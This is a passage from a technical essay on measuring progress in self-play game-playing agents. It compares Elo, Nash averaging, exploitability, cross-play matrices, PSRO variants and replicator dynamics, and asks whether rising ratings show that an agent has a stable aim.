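All these methods assume a full table, which takes many evaluations to fill. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) study how quickly different methods find a good ranking when an algorithm chooses which agents and task to sample next. They measured the ranking error after every sample, from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1, and averaged it over 10,000 samples. The figures below use an error measure that concentrates on the top three agents. The simulated data had eight agents and 50 tasks, with task rankings fairly close to one true ranking. The Atari data had eight agents and 57 games.

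| Method | Error, simulated data | Error, Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of scores | 0.003 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.241 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization looks for ratings that contradict as few of the observed preferences as possible. The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates its weights after every sample, and the simulated figure comes from one that solves the game again as data accumulate. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that Nash averaging does badly because it puts its weight on a few unfavourable tasks, whose rankings may be far from the true one. Elo did well on both data sets despite its known flaws.

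The comparison favours methods designed to find a consensus ranking. In the simulated data, every task's ranking is a noisy version of one true ranking, and for Atari, Lanctot and colleagues defined the truth as the ranking that disagrees least with the 57 games on average. Nash averaging instead aims to find the agents that perform well against the hardest mixture. The experiment also tests agents on tasks, not against each other. The same measure would make sense for the checkpoints of Run B, which have a true ranking, but not for those of Run A, where any ranking that put one style above another would be wrong.

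## Testing checkpoints against each other and reading the three measures together

Before reducing a table of results to one number per checkpoint, an evaluator can look at the table itself. A cross-play matrix gives every saved checkpoint's result against every other, in order of training. Each row is a checkpoint, each column is an opponent, and each cell gives the row's win rate. These are the matrices for the first four checkpoints of the two invented runs:

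| Run A | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 10% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Checkpoint 4 | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% |

| Run B | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 50% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1.2% |
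| Checkpoint 3 | 98.8% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Checkpoint 4 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 90% | 50% |

Cells below the diagonal show later checkpoints playing earlier ones. In Run B, all of these cells are above 50%, and the win rate is higher against older opponents. In Run A, the fourth checkpoint beats the third 90% of the time but scores only 50% against the first and 10% against the second. An agent that forgets how to handle old opponents loses to some of its earlier checkpoints in this way.

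If Run A continues, each checkpoint's win rates against successively older checkpoints repeat the sequence 90%, 10%, 50%, so equal values form diagonal stripes in the table. The stripes are visible only if the evaluator saves checkpoints often enough. If we kept every third checkpoint, all of them would play the same style and every cell would be 50%, as though the run had learned nothing. If we kept every second one, each checkpoint would lose 90% of its games to the one before it, as though the run were getting worse.

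The matrix is enough to compute Elo ratings and Nash averages. It gives only a lower bound on exploitability, equal to the highest payoff that any checkpoint in the matrix achieves against the one being tested. The bound is exact in Run A because the matrix contains the style that counters each checkpoint. A matrix of KataGo's own networks would probably not have revealed the ring attack.

### Ancestral opponents and master tournaments

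Researchers who evolved simulated predators and prey faced the same problem in the 1990s. In competitive coevolution, two populations evolve against each other, so the opposition improves, as it does in self-play. The individuals that do best against the current opposition produce the next generation.

Cliff and Miller (1995), who were evolving neural networks for pursuit and evasion, proposed a test called "current individual versus ancestral opponent", or CIAO. After evolution finishes, they play the best individual of each generation against the best opponent from its own generation and every earlier one, and draw the results as a shaded grid. According to Cartlidge and Bullock's *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (2004), Cliff and Miller expected continuous progress to produce a smooth gradation, because the oldest opponents would lose by the most, and regular cycling to produce diagonal bands,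 like the stripes in Run A.

Floreano and Nolfi extended the test in experiments with small mobile robots. A predator scored 1 for catching its prey and 0 otherwise, and the prey scored the reverse. According to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), in their "master tournament" the best individual of each generation plays against the best opponents of all generations, including later ones.

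Published grids rarely match the ideal patterns. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 grids in the literature, of which 8 showed progress, 4 showed no progress and 10 looked like tartan, an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. None had regular diagonal bands. Floreano and Nolfi had sometimes interpreted a tartan grid as evidence of cycling.

Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations to see what a known cycle looks like in the grid. Each player had a fixed probability of choosing each move. In the simplest version, the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the grid had diagonal bands, although these became clear only after image processing.

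Irregular cycles instead produced a tartan pattern. If both populations play rock from generation 50, and one switches to paper at generation 55 while the other switches to scissors at generation 60, the grid has a uniform block of five by ten generations. When populations keep their strategies for varying lengths of time, the blocks vary in size and no bands appear.

Random drift between strategies can also produce a tartan grid, so Cartlidge and Bullock recommend checking what the players do, for example by recording when the best players favour a particular move. The same caution applies to a cross-play matrix from self-play. Patches below the diagonal show that the agent did not improve evenly against all its earlier checkpoints, but to establish a cycle, the evaluator still has to find checkpoints that beat each other in a loop, over enough games to rule out chance.

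*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) reports that populations in competitive co-evolution experiments usually end up cycling through old strategies. It distinguishes local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against ancestors) and global progress (against opponents in general). In its main experiment, populations of 80 predators and 80 prey evolved for 150,000 generations. A master tournament between robots saved every 10,000 generations showed that robots generally did better against ancient opponents than against current ones. Later generations also did better than earlier ones against future opponents that neither had met.

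The future opponents are a useful addition because a learner can't have adapted to them specifically. We can make this comparison by reading down a column of a cross-play matrix. Against the fourth checkpoint of Run B, the first three score 0.1%, 1.2% and 10%, so they improve steadily against an opponent that none of them trained against. The corresponding scores in Run A are 50%, 90% and 10%. However, the future opponents still come from the same run as the learner.

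### The measures side by side

The table below gives each measurement for the fourth checkpoint of each run. The Elo figures are relative to the first checkpoint.

| Measurement | Question it answers | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, each checkpoint against its predecessor only | How large is the sum of the gains over each predecessor? | +1,145 | +1,145 |
| Elo, full round robin | How well does the checkpoint do overall against this pool? | 0 | +1,145 |
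| Exploitability | How much does the best possible opponent win? | 0.8 | 0.999996 |
| Nash average within the first four checkpoints | How does it do against the pool's equilibrium mixture? | 0 (first checkpoint: 0) | 0 (first checkpoint: −6.592) |
| Cross-play against checkpoints 3, 2 and 1 | Does it beat its ancestors? | 90%, 10%, 50% | 90%, 98.8%, 99.9% |

Run B looks worse than Run A on exploitability alone for the first eight checkpoints, and better only at the tenth, because the best player in Run B's game is so strong. Exploitability is therefore a poor way to compare the progress of runs in different games.

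Exploitability hardly changes in either run over the first seven checkpoints, so even combined with Elo ratings from games between neighbouring checkpoints, it doesn't show early on which run is improving. The cross-play matrix shows the difference at the third checkpoint, which wins 10% of its games against the first in Run A and 98.8% in Run B.

### How training reports of 2026 measured progress

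Ding measured the badminton agents against a fixed pool of 30 checkpoints, saved every 200,000 training steps, and fitted Elo-style ratings to the results. When the agents trained mostly against recent checkpoints, the ratings stopped rising at about 3 million steps. Ding then continued training with a broader mix, drawing 70% of opponents from the run's history, and the ratings kept rising until 5 to 6 million steps. These figures are averages over five runs, which varied individually. The later gains show that the agents still had more to learn about the game at the first plateau, but had stopped improving against that set of training opponents.

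The matrix for one of Ding's runs has a visible boundary near 3 million steps. Checkpoints from after that point beat many of the earlier ones by wide margins. The matrix also has patches away from the diagonal, which Ding interprets as differences in style and possible evidence that the agents aren't transitive. Noise should produce a few odd cells. With 30 checkpoints there are 435 pairings, and if all of them were exactly even, the later checkpoint would win 40% or less of 200 rallies in about one pairing. A block of neighbouring cells with the same unexpected result is better evidence, because the noise in each cell is independent.

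*The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* compares two training methods for the GuanDan card game, both starting from the same frozen parent agent. One method adds a training signal, the change in a team's predicted chance of winning the match after each round. In the first five pairs of runs, the average payoff against the parent was 0.120 without the signal and 0.154 with it. The methods also played each other directly at eight points in training, and the results fluctuated around zero across all ten pairs. From the fifth point to the last, the average result changed by −0.0175 (95% interval −0.116 to 0.093).

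An agent's behaviour can also change greatly while its rating stays flat. Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, trained simulated humanoid robots to play tag, with one neural network playing both the pursuer and the evader. Each saved checkpoint played 4,096 games, split evenly among all earlier checkpoints. On a scale where the untrained network is rated 0, the Elo rating rose sharply for about 5,000 training iterations, then stayed near 1,200 until the curve ended at 40,000.

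Hogg and colleagues' matrix of results between pursuer and evader checkpoints shows that play continued to change. At about iteration 19,000, the pursuer started winning more often against earlier evaders. The evader improved against earlier pursuers between iterations 12,000 and 16,000, and again between 39,000 and 43,000. The researchers interpret this as the two roles trading advantages, and point out that a flat rating means only that later checkpoints are not uniformly stronger than earlier ones.

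This interpretation is plausible, but the single rating makes it hard to check. Checkpoints played a randomly assigned role in each game, so one that became a better pursuer and a worse evader could keep the same rating. Separate ratings for the two roles would show this. Hogg and colleagues also did only one training run, so we don't know whether the same shifts would happen again.

A running total can instead suggest progress where there is none. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* measures the newest network's win rate over its last ten games against each past network and adds up the results. The resulting curve is nearly a straight line, which the paper interprets as steady improvement. But the number of past networks seems, from the description, to grow during training, in which case the total would rise even if the average win rate stayed the same.

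In Run A, the totals for checkpoints 4, 7 and 10 are 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5, which lie exactly on a straight line. In Run B, the tenth checkpoint has a total of 8.89 out of a possible 9. Dividing by the number of opponents gives 50% for Run A and 98.7% for Run B. The straight line alone would not have shown that the Go program became strong, but the program also reached 5 dan against people on an online server.

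### Sampling error

All these measurements are estimates from a limited number of games. If two players are even and can't draw, the standard error of the win rate over n games is √(0.25/n), or 5 percentage points for 100 games. Near an even score, the slope of the rating formula is 400/(ln 10 × 0.25), or about 695 Elo points per unit of probability, so one percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points. A rating from 100 games therefore has a standard error of about 35 Elo points and a 95% interval of about ±68 points.

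When a checkpoint plays 100 games against an even opponent without draws, the estimated Elo difference between them has a standard error of about 35 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so it takes about 4,800 games to reduce it to 5 points. If two checkpoints each play 100 games against the same even opponent, the difference between their ratings has a standard error of about 49 points. Draws reduce the error because they make individual results vary less. Lopsided scores increase it, so a checkpoint that wins 90% of 100 games without draws has a standard error of about 58 points against that opponent.

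In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program with little compute (2.5 days on a machine with eight GPUs). To test whether late training still helped, Braun played three checkpoints against the chess engine Stockfish, with 100 games for each combination of checkpoint and search setting. The search setting is the number of continuations the program examines before each move.

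| Checkpoint | Rating at 64 searches | Rating at 400 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2,331 | 2,710 |
| 960 | 2,335 | 2,714 |
| 1020 | 2,347 | 2,658 |

The rating rose by 16 points at 64 searches but showed no sustained gain at 400 searches. The standard errors, calculated from the numbers of wins, draws and losses, are about 43 points for the 16-point gain and about 39 points for the 52-point drop at 400 searches. These matches can't show whether the program was improving slowly, standing still or getting slightly worse.

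Braun has better evidence from later in training, when 28 successive tests were run over 9.2 hours. The last 14 tests averaged 3 rating points higher than the first 14. If each test had a standard error of about 30 points, this difference would have a standard error of about 11, so a gain of 50 points over that period is very unlikely but a gain of 20 is possible. Braun concludes that further training brought diminishing returns, but adds that the results don't rule out further improvement.

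The choice of reference opponent added a separate error. With 100 searches, Braun's final program was rated 2,328 against one setting of Stockfish and 2,456 against a stronger one. The 128-point gap is about three standard errors, so it is probably not just noise. With 100,000 searches, the gap was only 4 points. Braun lists other possible causes, including errors in Stockfish's assumed ratings, the effect of draws and particular matchups, but the match results can't separate their effects.

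Playing more games also doesn't account for differences between training runs. It measures one checkpoint more precisely, but not the average effect of the training method. In the GuanDan experiment, the researchers selected one checkpoint trained with the extra signal and ran 1,000 pairs of matches against its counterpart. It won 57.2% of them, with an average payoff of 0.143 and a 95% interval from 0.103 to 0.183. But when they trained five new pairs of runs, the signal didn't help in any of them, and the average effect was −0.056, with an interval from −0.083 to −0.030. Over all ten pairs, the average was −0.030, and the interval included zero.

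### What a training report should publish

A reader can tell Run A from Run B if the report includes the full cross-play matrix, along with the number of games and draws in each cell and the training interval between checkpoints. The reader can then recompute the Elo ratings for a different match schedule, look for cycles and work out the Nash averages. If a full matrix would take too many games, each checkpoint should at least play a spread of older ones.

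Some information can't be recovered from the matrix, so the report should also give:

- results against opponents from outside the run, with the source of their ratings if they serve as anchors;
- exploitability, either exact or as a lower bound from a trained attacker, with the same attack budget for every checkpoint;
- separate results for each role in games where the roles differ;
- results from several independent training runs, with the variation between them.

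If a report can include only one number beside the rating curve, the final checkpoint's lowest win rate against any earlier checkpoint is a good choice. For the four checkpoints above, this is 10% in Run A and 90% in Run B. As with the best of several attackers, the evaluator should replay that pairing and publish the result of the new games.

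## Whether self-play climbs a fixed function

In most machine learning, training raises a score whose definition never changes. In self-play, the score is the result against the latest opponent, which changes whenever a new checkpoint replaces it. Training may still raise some fixed quantity, such as a rating that holds against every opponent. Whether it does depends on the game and the algorithm, and researchers have proved or disproved it for several combinations.

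### One direction of improvement in transitive games

Suppose agent v's payoff against agent w is exactly f(v) − f(w), for some rating function f. The algorithm improves v by following the gradient of this payoff, the direction in which a small change to v's weights raises it fastest. The opponent is frozen, so f(w) is constant and the gradient is that of f(v) alone. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, the gradient is therefore the same against every opponent. Naive self-play trains the second version to raise f(v) − f(v₁) and the third to raise f(v) − f(v₂). These objectives differ only by a constant, so the whole run climbs f.

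Under Elo's formula the gradient's direction is also the same, but its size is multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is v's chance of winning. In Run B, this factor is 0.25 against an equal opponent, 0.09 against an opponent one step behind and 0.012 against one two steps behind. Self-play and training against a fixed weak opponent climb the same function, but the gradient is much larger in self-play.

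In such a game, any version that wins more than half its games against its predecessor has a higher f. The run can still stall below the best possible agent if no small change to the weights raises f.

The argument needs a rating function that fits the results. If the agents only have an order of strength, other measures can get worse while self-play moves up that order. Suppose Y beats X with an average payoff of 0.2, Z beats X with 0.1, and Z beats Y every time. Self-play that goes from X to Y to Z moves up the order at each step, but exploitability rises from 0.2 to 1 before it falls to 0.

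### Cyclic games

In a cyclic game, the direction of improvement depends on the opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc and the payoff to v against w is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁, the same signed area that mElo uses. The gradient for v is (w₂, −w₁), which depends only on w.

An agent that trains against itself therefore moves at right angles to the line from the centre to its position. If the step size is η and the agent is at distance d from the centre, the new version beats the old one by ηd². The agent also spirals outwards, with d growing by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step until it reaches the edge. The centre is the equilibrium, and an agent's exploitability is proportional to its distance from it, so until the agent reaches the edge, each new version is easier to exploit than the one it beats.

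For mixtures of strategies, the standard model is replicator dynamics. Biologists use it to describe frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common the other types are. If x_i is the share of the population that plays strategy i, and A is the table of payoffs, then

dx_i/dt = x_i × ((Ax)_i − x·Ax).

Here (Ax)_i is strategy i's payoff against the current population and x·Ax is the population's average payoff, so strategies that do better than average spread. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) analyses a single population that plays against itself, the closest match to self-play.

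When one strategy's gain is another's loss, A(i, j) = −A(j, i), so x·Ax = −x·Ax and the average payoff is always 0. But if the game is transitive, with payoffs equal to differences of ratings, the population's average rating increases at a rate equal to the variance of the ratings.

In a cyclic game with an equilibrium p that uses every strategy (an interior equilibrium), the natural candidate is the distance to p. The usual measure is relative entropy, D = Σ p_i ln(p_i/x_i), which is 0 only when x equals p. But it doesn't change either:

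dD/dt = −Σ p_i × (dx_i/dt)/x_i = −p·Ax + x·Ax = −p·Ax
p·Ax = −x·Ap = 0, because every strategy scores exactly 0 against p.

In rock-paper-scissors, a constant D means that the product of the three shares stays constant. A population that starts with half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors therefore moves round a closed loop on which the product is always 1/32. With payoffs of +1 and −1, its exploitability varies between about 0.13 and 0.27 each time round the loop.

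Boone and Piliouras prove that every such path is a closed loop when the game has three strategies and an interior equilibrium. No function of the current mixture, including its distance to equilibrium, can therefore measure progress, because it returns to its starting value after each lap and any rise must be offset by a fall. With more strategies the paths need not close, but almost all of them return arbitrarily close to their starting points infinitely often. For two separate learners, the sum of their distances to equilibrium stays constant (*A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games*, 2023).

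If the game has no interior equilibrium, D falls, provided we measure it to an equilibrium that uses as many strategies as possible. Strategies that belong to no equilibrium die out. Boone and Piliouras add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors, "fork", which loses 10 to each of the others. From two different starting points, the fork disappears. In one case the population settles at the equilibrium, and in the other the remaining three moves keep cycling. Training on a game like this would make real progress at first and then stop, while new versions kept beating old ones.

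### Discrete steps make the cycle worse

Real algorithms update in steps. Multiplicative weights, the step-by-step version of replicator dynamics, multiplies each share by e^(η(Ax)_i), where η is the step size, and rescales the shares so that they sum to 1. Each update changes D by

ln Σ x_i e^(η(Ax)_i).

The average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average payoff, which is e⁰ = 1, so this change is never negative. It is positive unless all the strategies in use have equal payoffs. The population therefore spirals away from the equilibrium.

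Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove the corresponding result for two-player games with interior equilibria. Play moves towards the boundary, where some strategies have almost no weight. The result holds for a wider family of algorithms and for step sizes that shrink over time. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proves convergence to the boundary for any constant step size, unless play starts at the equilibrium. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds the same tendency in a randomized version of the algorithm.

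These theorems apply to algorithms that adjust the share of each strategy in a list separately. A neural network changes its play in many situations at once, so the theorems don't prove that a particular network will cycle. They do show that self-play has no general tendency to approach equilibrium, even when every step is calculated exactly.

### The worst case as a fixed target

One reply is that even rock-paper-scissors has a function that doesn't depend on the current opponent, namely a strategy's worst-case payoff, which is the lowest average payoff it gets against any opponent. In any finite symmetric zero-sum game, this equals minus the strategy's exploitability. Its maximum is 0, which only equilibrium strategies reach, so every such game has a fixed target.

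Self-play doesn't necessarily improve an agent's worst-case payoff, which stays at −0.8 at every checkpoint in Run A and gets worse in the disc game. To improve it reliably, an algorithm has to do something other than beat its latest version.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's earlier play. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the average strategies approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

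Ordinary rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. Suppose a player starts with rock and switches moves whenever two best responses tie. The player then uses rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times and so on. After nine rounds, the player has used rock four times, paper twice and scissors three times. The best response to that mixture is rock or paper, and each wins 1/9 per game on average. After n rounds, the exploitability of the average strategy is exactly 1/n. The current strategy is always a single move, so its exploitability is always 1.

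Training does approach a fixed strategy here, but only on average. An evaluator who tested the latest agent would see an endless cycle. To use the average strategy, a developer has to keep all the checkpoints and pick one at random before each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture. Boone and Piliouras note a similar property of replicator dynamics, where the average strategy over one cycle is an equilibrium, although the population never reaches it.

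### Methods whose current strategy converges

Averaging many neural networks is inconvenient, so researchers have looked for algorithms whose latest strategy converges. One approach, regularisation, changes the game slightly by rewarding randomness. In the replicator equation, replace each payoff (Ax)_i with (Ax)_i − τ ln x_i, where τ sets the strength of the bonus. Rare strategies now earn more than common ones. The new game has a single equilibrium p_τ, and the same kind of calculation as before gives

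dD/dt = −τ × (Σ p_τ,i ln(p_τ,i/x_i) + Σ x_i ln(x_i/p_τ,i)),

where D is now the distance to p_τ. The right-hand side is negative everywhere except at p_τ, so the current strategy approaches p_τ and D falls at least as fast as e^(−τt). In rock-paper-scissors p_τ is the even mixture, and the cycle becomes an inward spiral.

In other games p_τ differs from the true equilibrium. If one move always beats the other, with a payoff of 1, the regularised equilibrium still plays the losing move with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)), which is about 0.7% when τ is 0.2. A smaller τ reduces the bias but also slows convergence.

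Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) and R-NaD, two algorithms in Rudolph and colleagues' exact comparison, rely on this effect. R-NaD reduces the bias by repeating the process. Each time play settles, it penalises distance from the strategy just reached and solves the changed game again. The proof above assumes exact payoffs and continuous time, so it explains why a randomness bonus can stop cycling but gives no guarantee for a large network that learns from sampled games.

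Optimistic methods change the update rather than the game. They extrapolate from the latest change in payoffs, as though the opponent's next move would continue the trend. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that the current strategy converges under an optimistic version of multiplicative weights for a class of problems that includes two-player zero-sum games.

*Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) describes another variant, for which D falls at every iteration until play is close to equilibrium. The proof assumes that the game has only one equilibrium. Zero-sum games with randomly chosen payoffs almost always do, but games like tic-tac-toe, where many strategies always draw, do not.

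### Training against the population's equilibrium

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep a population and use its meta-game to choose the opponents. The "oracle" is a training routine that returns an approximate best response. The basic version works as follows:

1. Play all the agents in the population against each other and find the equilibrium of the resulting table.
2. Train a new agent against that mixture, drawing an opponent according to the equilibrium weights for each game.
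3. Add the new agent to the population and return to step 1.
4. Stop when the new agent can't beat the mixture.

No agent in the population can beat the population's equilibrium mixture on average, so a response that does must be new. A finite game has finitely many strategies, so with exact best responses the process must eventually stop. At that point no strategy in the game beats the mixture, which is therefore an equilibrium of the full game. With learned responses, the process can also stop because training failed to find a better agent, as happened in Timbers and colleagues' attack on a chess program.

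In a transitive game, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the best agent and PSRO reduces to self-play. In Run A, PSRO stops after three agents, because nothing beats an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors. This is right if the goal is an unbeatable mixture, but Balduzzi and colleagues consider it a failure, because they want the population to learn the full range of strategies the game allows. In the disc game, the population could still find more decisive versions of its moves, but training against the equilibrium mixture doesn't reward finding them.

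Their alternative, rectified PSRO, trains each agent that has positive weight only against the agents it beats or ties. Training rock to do better against paper would make it more like scissors, and the population would become less varied. Rectified PSRO raises effective diversity, the equilibrium-weighted sum of all the winning margins. For the three styles in Run A, this is 3 × (1/9) × 2.197, or 0.73. Like the latest opponent, effective diversity is not a fixed target, because it drops to 0 if a champion that beats everyone joins the population.

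Balduzzi and colleagues compared these methods on two games. In Blotto, each player divided 10 coins among three areas, and whoever won the most areas won the game. In differentiable Lotto, players placed points on a plane to attract nine "customers". Each method could call the training routine the same number of times. Rectified PSRO had better relative population performance than naive self-play, basic PSRO and uniform PSRO, which trains against all past agents equally and is close to fictitious play. Basic and uniform PSRO performed about equally well.

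On Blotto, self-play narrowly beat basic PSRO and the equal-weights version when all its past agents were counted. This result supports keeping old agents more than it supports choosing opponents by equilibrium. Relative performance also shows only which population is ahead. The exact exploitability of each population's mixture would have shown how much progress towards equilibrium each method made, and it would have been easy to calculate because there are only 66 ways to divide 10 coins among three areas.

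### Population exploitability

Even with exact best responses, basic PSRO can increase exploitability from one step to the next. In the earlier example, suppose the population contains only X, whose exploitability is 0.2. The best response is Y, and the equilibrium of the new population is Y alone, which has an exploitability of 1. A mixture that plays X with probability 10/11 and Y with probability 1/11 would have an exploitability of only 0.18.

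The second figure is the population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population can achieve. It can't rise when an agent joins, because all the old mixtures are still available. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, use the same idea with the opposite sign and call it population effectivity. They tested variants of PSRO on a game that combines cycles with ordinary differences in skill. Two variants had almost equal effectivity against the strongest opponents tested, at −0.125 and −0.126, but the exploitability of their equilibrium mixtures, the standard way of mixing a population, was 0.13 and 0.41 respectively.

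Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, make population exploitability the training target. They first prove that relying on the population's own results can be extremely slow. For any rule that chooses the opponent mixture from that table alone, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy in the game. Their method, Global PSRO, adds agents in two phases:

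1. It trains candidate agents against several mixtures, one from a standard rule and the rest random.
2. It estimates what the population exploitability would be with each candidate added, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also adds the best response found while making that estimate.

With exact best responses, the method is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in finitely many steps if the standard rule is. In the largest experiment, on the 13-card bidding game Goofspiel, all methods trained for 153.6 million steps:

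| Method | Estimated population exploitability |
|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.046 |
| Best rival (shares one network across the population) | 0.132 |
| Basic PSRO | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights on all past agents | 0.230 |

Global PSRO also did better than basic PSRO on Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, but slightly worse on Kuhn poker, a tiny game. Choosing among the candidates at random removed much of the gain, so the selection step appears to matter.

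The Goofspiel estimates are noisy. Global PSRO's figure rises from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, although true population exploitability can't rise as a population grows. An error of that size is too small to explain the gap between Global PSRO and basic PSRO, but each figure is an average of only four runs.

### When training optimises something fixed

| Training method | Game | What happens to a fixed quantity |
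|---|---|---|
| Naive self-play | A rating function fits all results | The rating rises whenever a new version beats the last |
| Naive self-play | Transitive, but no rating function fits | Each winner is higher in the order, but exploitability can rise |
| Replicator dynamics | Cyclic, with an interior equilibrium | Distance to equilibrium stays constant |
| Multiplicative weights | Cyclic, with an interior equilibrium | Distance to equilibrium grows |
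| Fictitious play | Any finite two-player zero-sum game | The average strategy's exploitability tends to 0 |
| Regularised replicator dynamics | Any finite symmetric zero-sum game | Distance to the regularised equilibrium falls |
| PSRO with exact best responses | Any finite two-player zero-sum game | Population exploitability never rises and reaches 0 |

For large neural networks, every row is an approximation, because training doesn't produce exact payoffs or exact best responses. The first row also requires the rating function to fit every agent that training might produce. This is impossible in Go, because KataGo, its adversary and the novice form a cycle. A rating function may still describe KataGo's own checkpoints well.

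In games that fall between those in the first row and the cyclic ones, a large enough population may get past the cycles. But a developer who wants to claim that a run optimised worst-case performance would need to measure exploitability, or a lower bound on it, during training.

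## Whether a rising rating shows that an agent pursues a stable objective

Even when self-play optimizes a fixed function, the agents it produces may not aim to maximize it. Here, an agent has an aim if we can predict its moves better by assuming that it chooses them to bring about some outcome. The aim is stable if the same outcome explains the choices of successive checkpoints, including in situations that never came up in training.

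To get from a rising rating to a stable aim takes five steps:

1. The agent's rating rises during training.
2. Later checkpoints therefore win more games against the opponent pool.
3. One ordering of strength therefore underlies the results, and the agent is moving up it.
4. An aim to win is therefore the best explanation of the agent's choices.
5. The agent will therefore keep that aim against new opponents and in new situations.

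| Claim | How it can be false while the rating rises | Evidence needed beyond the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoints win more | Ratings from games between neighbours can rise round a cycle | Every checkpoint's win rate against the same fixed pool |
| One ordering underlies the results | A higher total can hide losses to particular opponents | The cross-play matrix, a check for cycles, and outside opponents |
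| An aim to win explains the choices | Different ways of choosing moves can produce the same results | Moves in positions where winning conflicts with other aims |
| The aim holds elsewhere | Winning and some other aim may coincide in every situation tested | The same test with unfamiliar opponents and positions |

The second claim is already false for Run A, because its fourth checkpoint plays exactly like its first. The first three claims are true for Run B by construction, but the win rates don't show how any checkpoint chooses its moves.

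An ordering of agents by strength supports the claim that an agent is getting stronger, but it is weak evidence that the agent pursues an objective. A chess program can move up a perfect ordering by storing more and more good replies, without aiming at anything. An agent can also have a constant aim in a game with no such ordering, as when a rock-paper-scissors player always tries to counter the opponent's last move.

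### The case for an aim to win

The rules and the reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, stay the same throughout training. A new opponent changes which moves win, but the goal is still to win. On this view, Run A's switches from rock to paper to scissors are no evidence of a changing objective, because each choice beats the latest opponent.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known argument for describing a game-playing program as having goals. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. The person could trace its physical states or work through its program, but the best machines of the time were already too complex for either. The remaining option, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to assume that the computer has certain information and goals and to work out its most rational move. He defines an intentional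 system as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it "really" has them.

If Dennett is right, a rising rating is fairly direct evidence that an agent pursues a stable objective. A stronger agent plays the best move more often, so the prediction that it will play to win becomes more accurate as training continues. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) apply the same reasoning to AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win at the game of go" is short.

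Self-play also tends to remove substitute aims. Suppose a chess agent tries to capture as many pieces as possible. An opponent that learns to sacrifice pieces for checkmate will beat it, and in self-play the opponent is a copy that keeps learning. Over millions of games, training should therefore weaken any substitute aim that makes the agent lose. This depends on the opponents finding the weakness. KataGo's self-play opponents missed one that an adversary from outside the training run found.

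Dennett writes that successful predictions don't confirm any particular picture of how the system works inside, so they can't show that a network represents winning. In his chess example, the goals come from the rules of the game, so the person predicting the computer's moves doesn't have to infer them from its play. These goals include checkmate, winning pieces and defence, and two programs of equal strength could weight them differently.

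### Winning often and winning by a lot

In Go, the player with more points wins, so one agent might maximise its probability of winning and another its average margin in points. These aims can conflict. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) points out that a player can have a positive average margin and still be more likely to lose, for instance when a narrow defeat is likely but there is a small chance of capturing a large group.

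Suppose an agent has to choose between two moves:

| | If it wins | If it loses | Probability of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe move | By 0.5 points | By 0.5 points | 90% | +0.4 |
| Ambitious move | By 20.5 points | By 5.5 points | 60% | +10.1 |

An agent that maximises its chance of winning plays safer moves than one that maximises its margin. According to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), programs in the AlphaGo family maximise the chance of winning without any knowledge of the score, so when they are ahead they give away points and often win by a small margin.

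KataGo has a mixed aim. As *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains, its search maximises the sum of two terms. The first is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If x is the final difference in points, the second is

c × f((x − x₀)/b).

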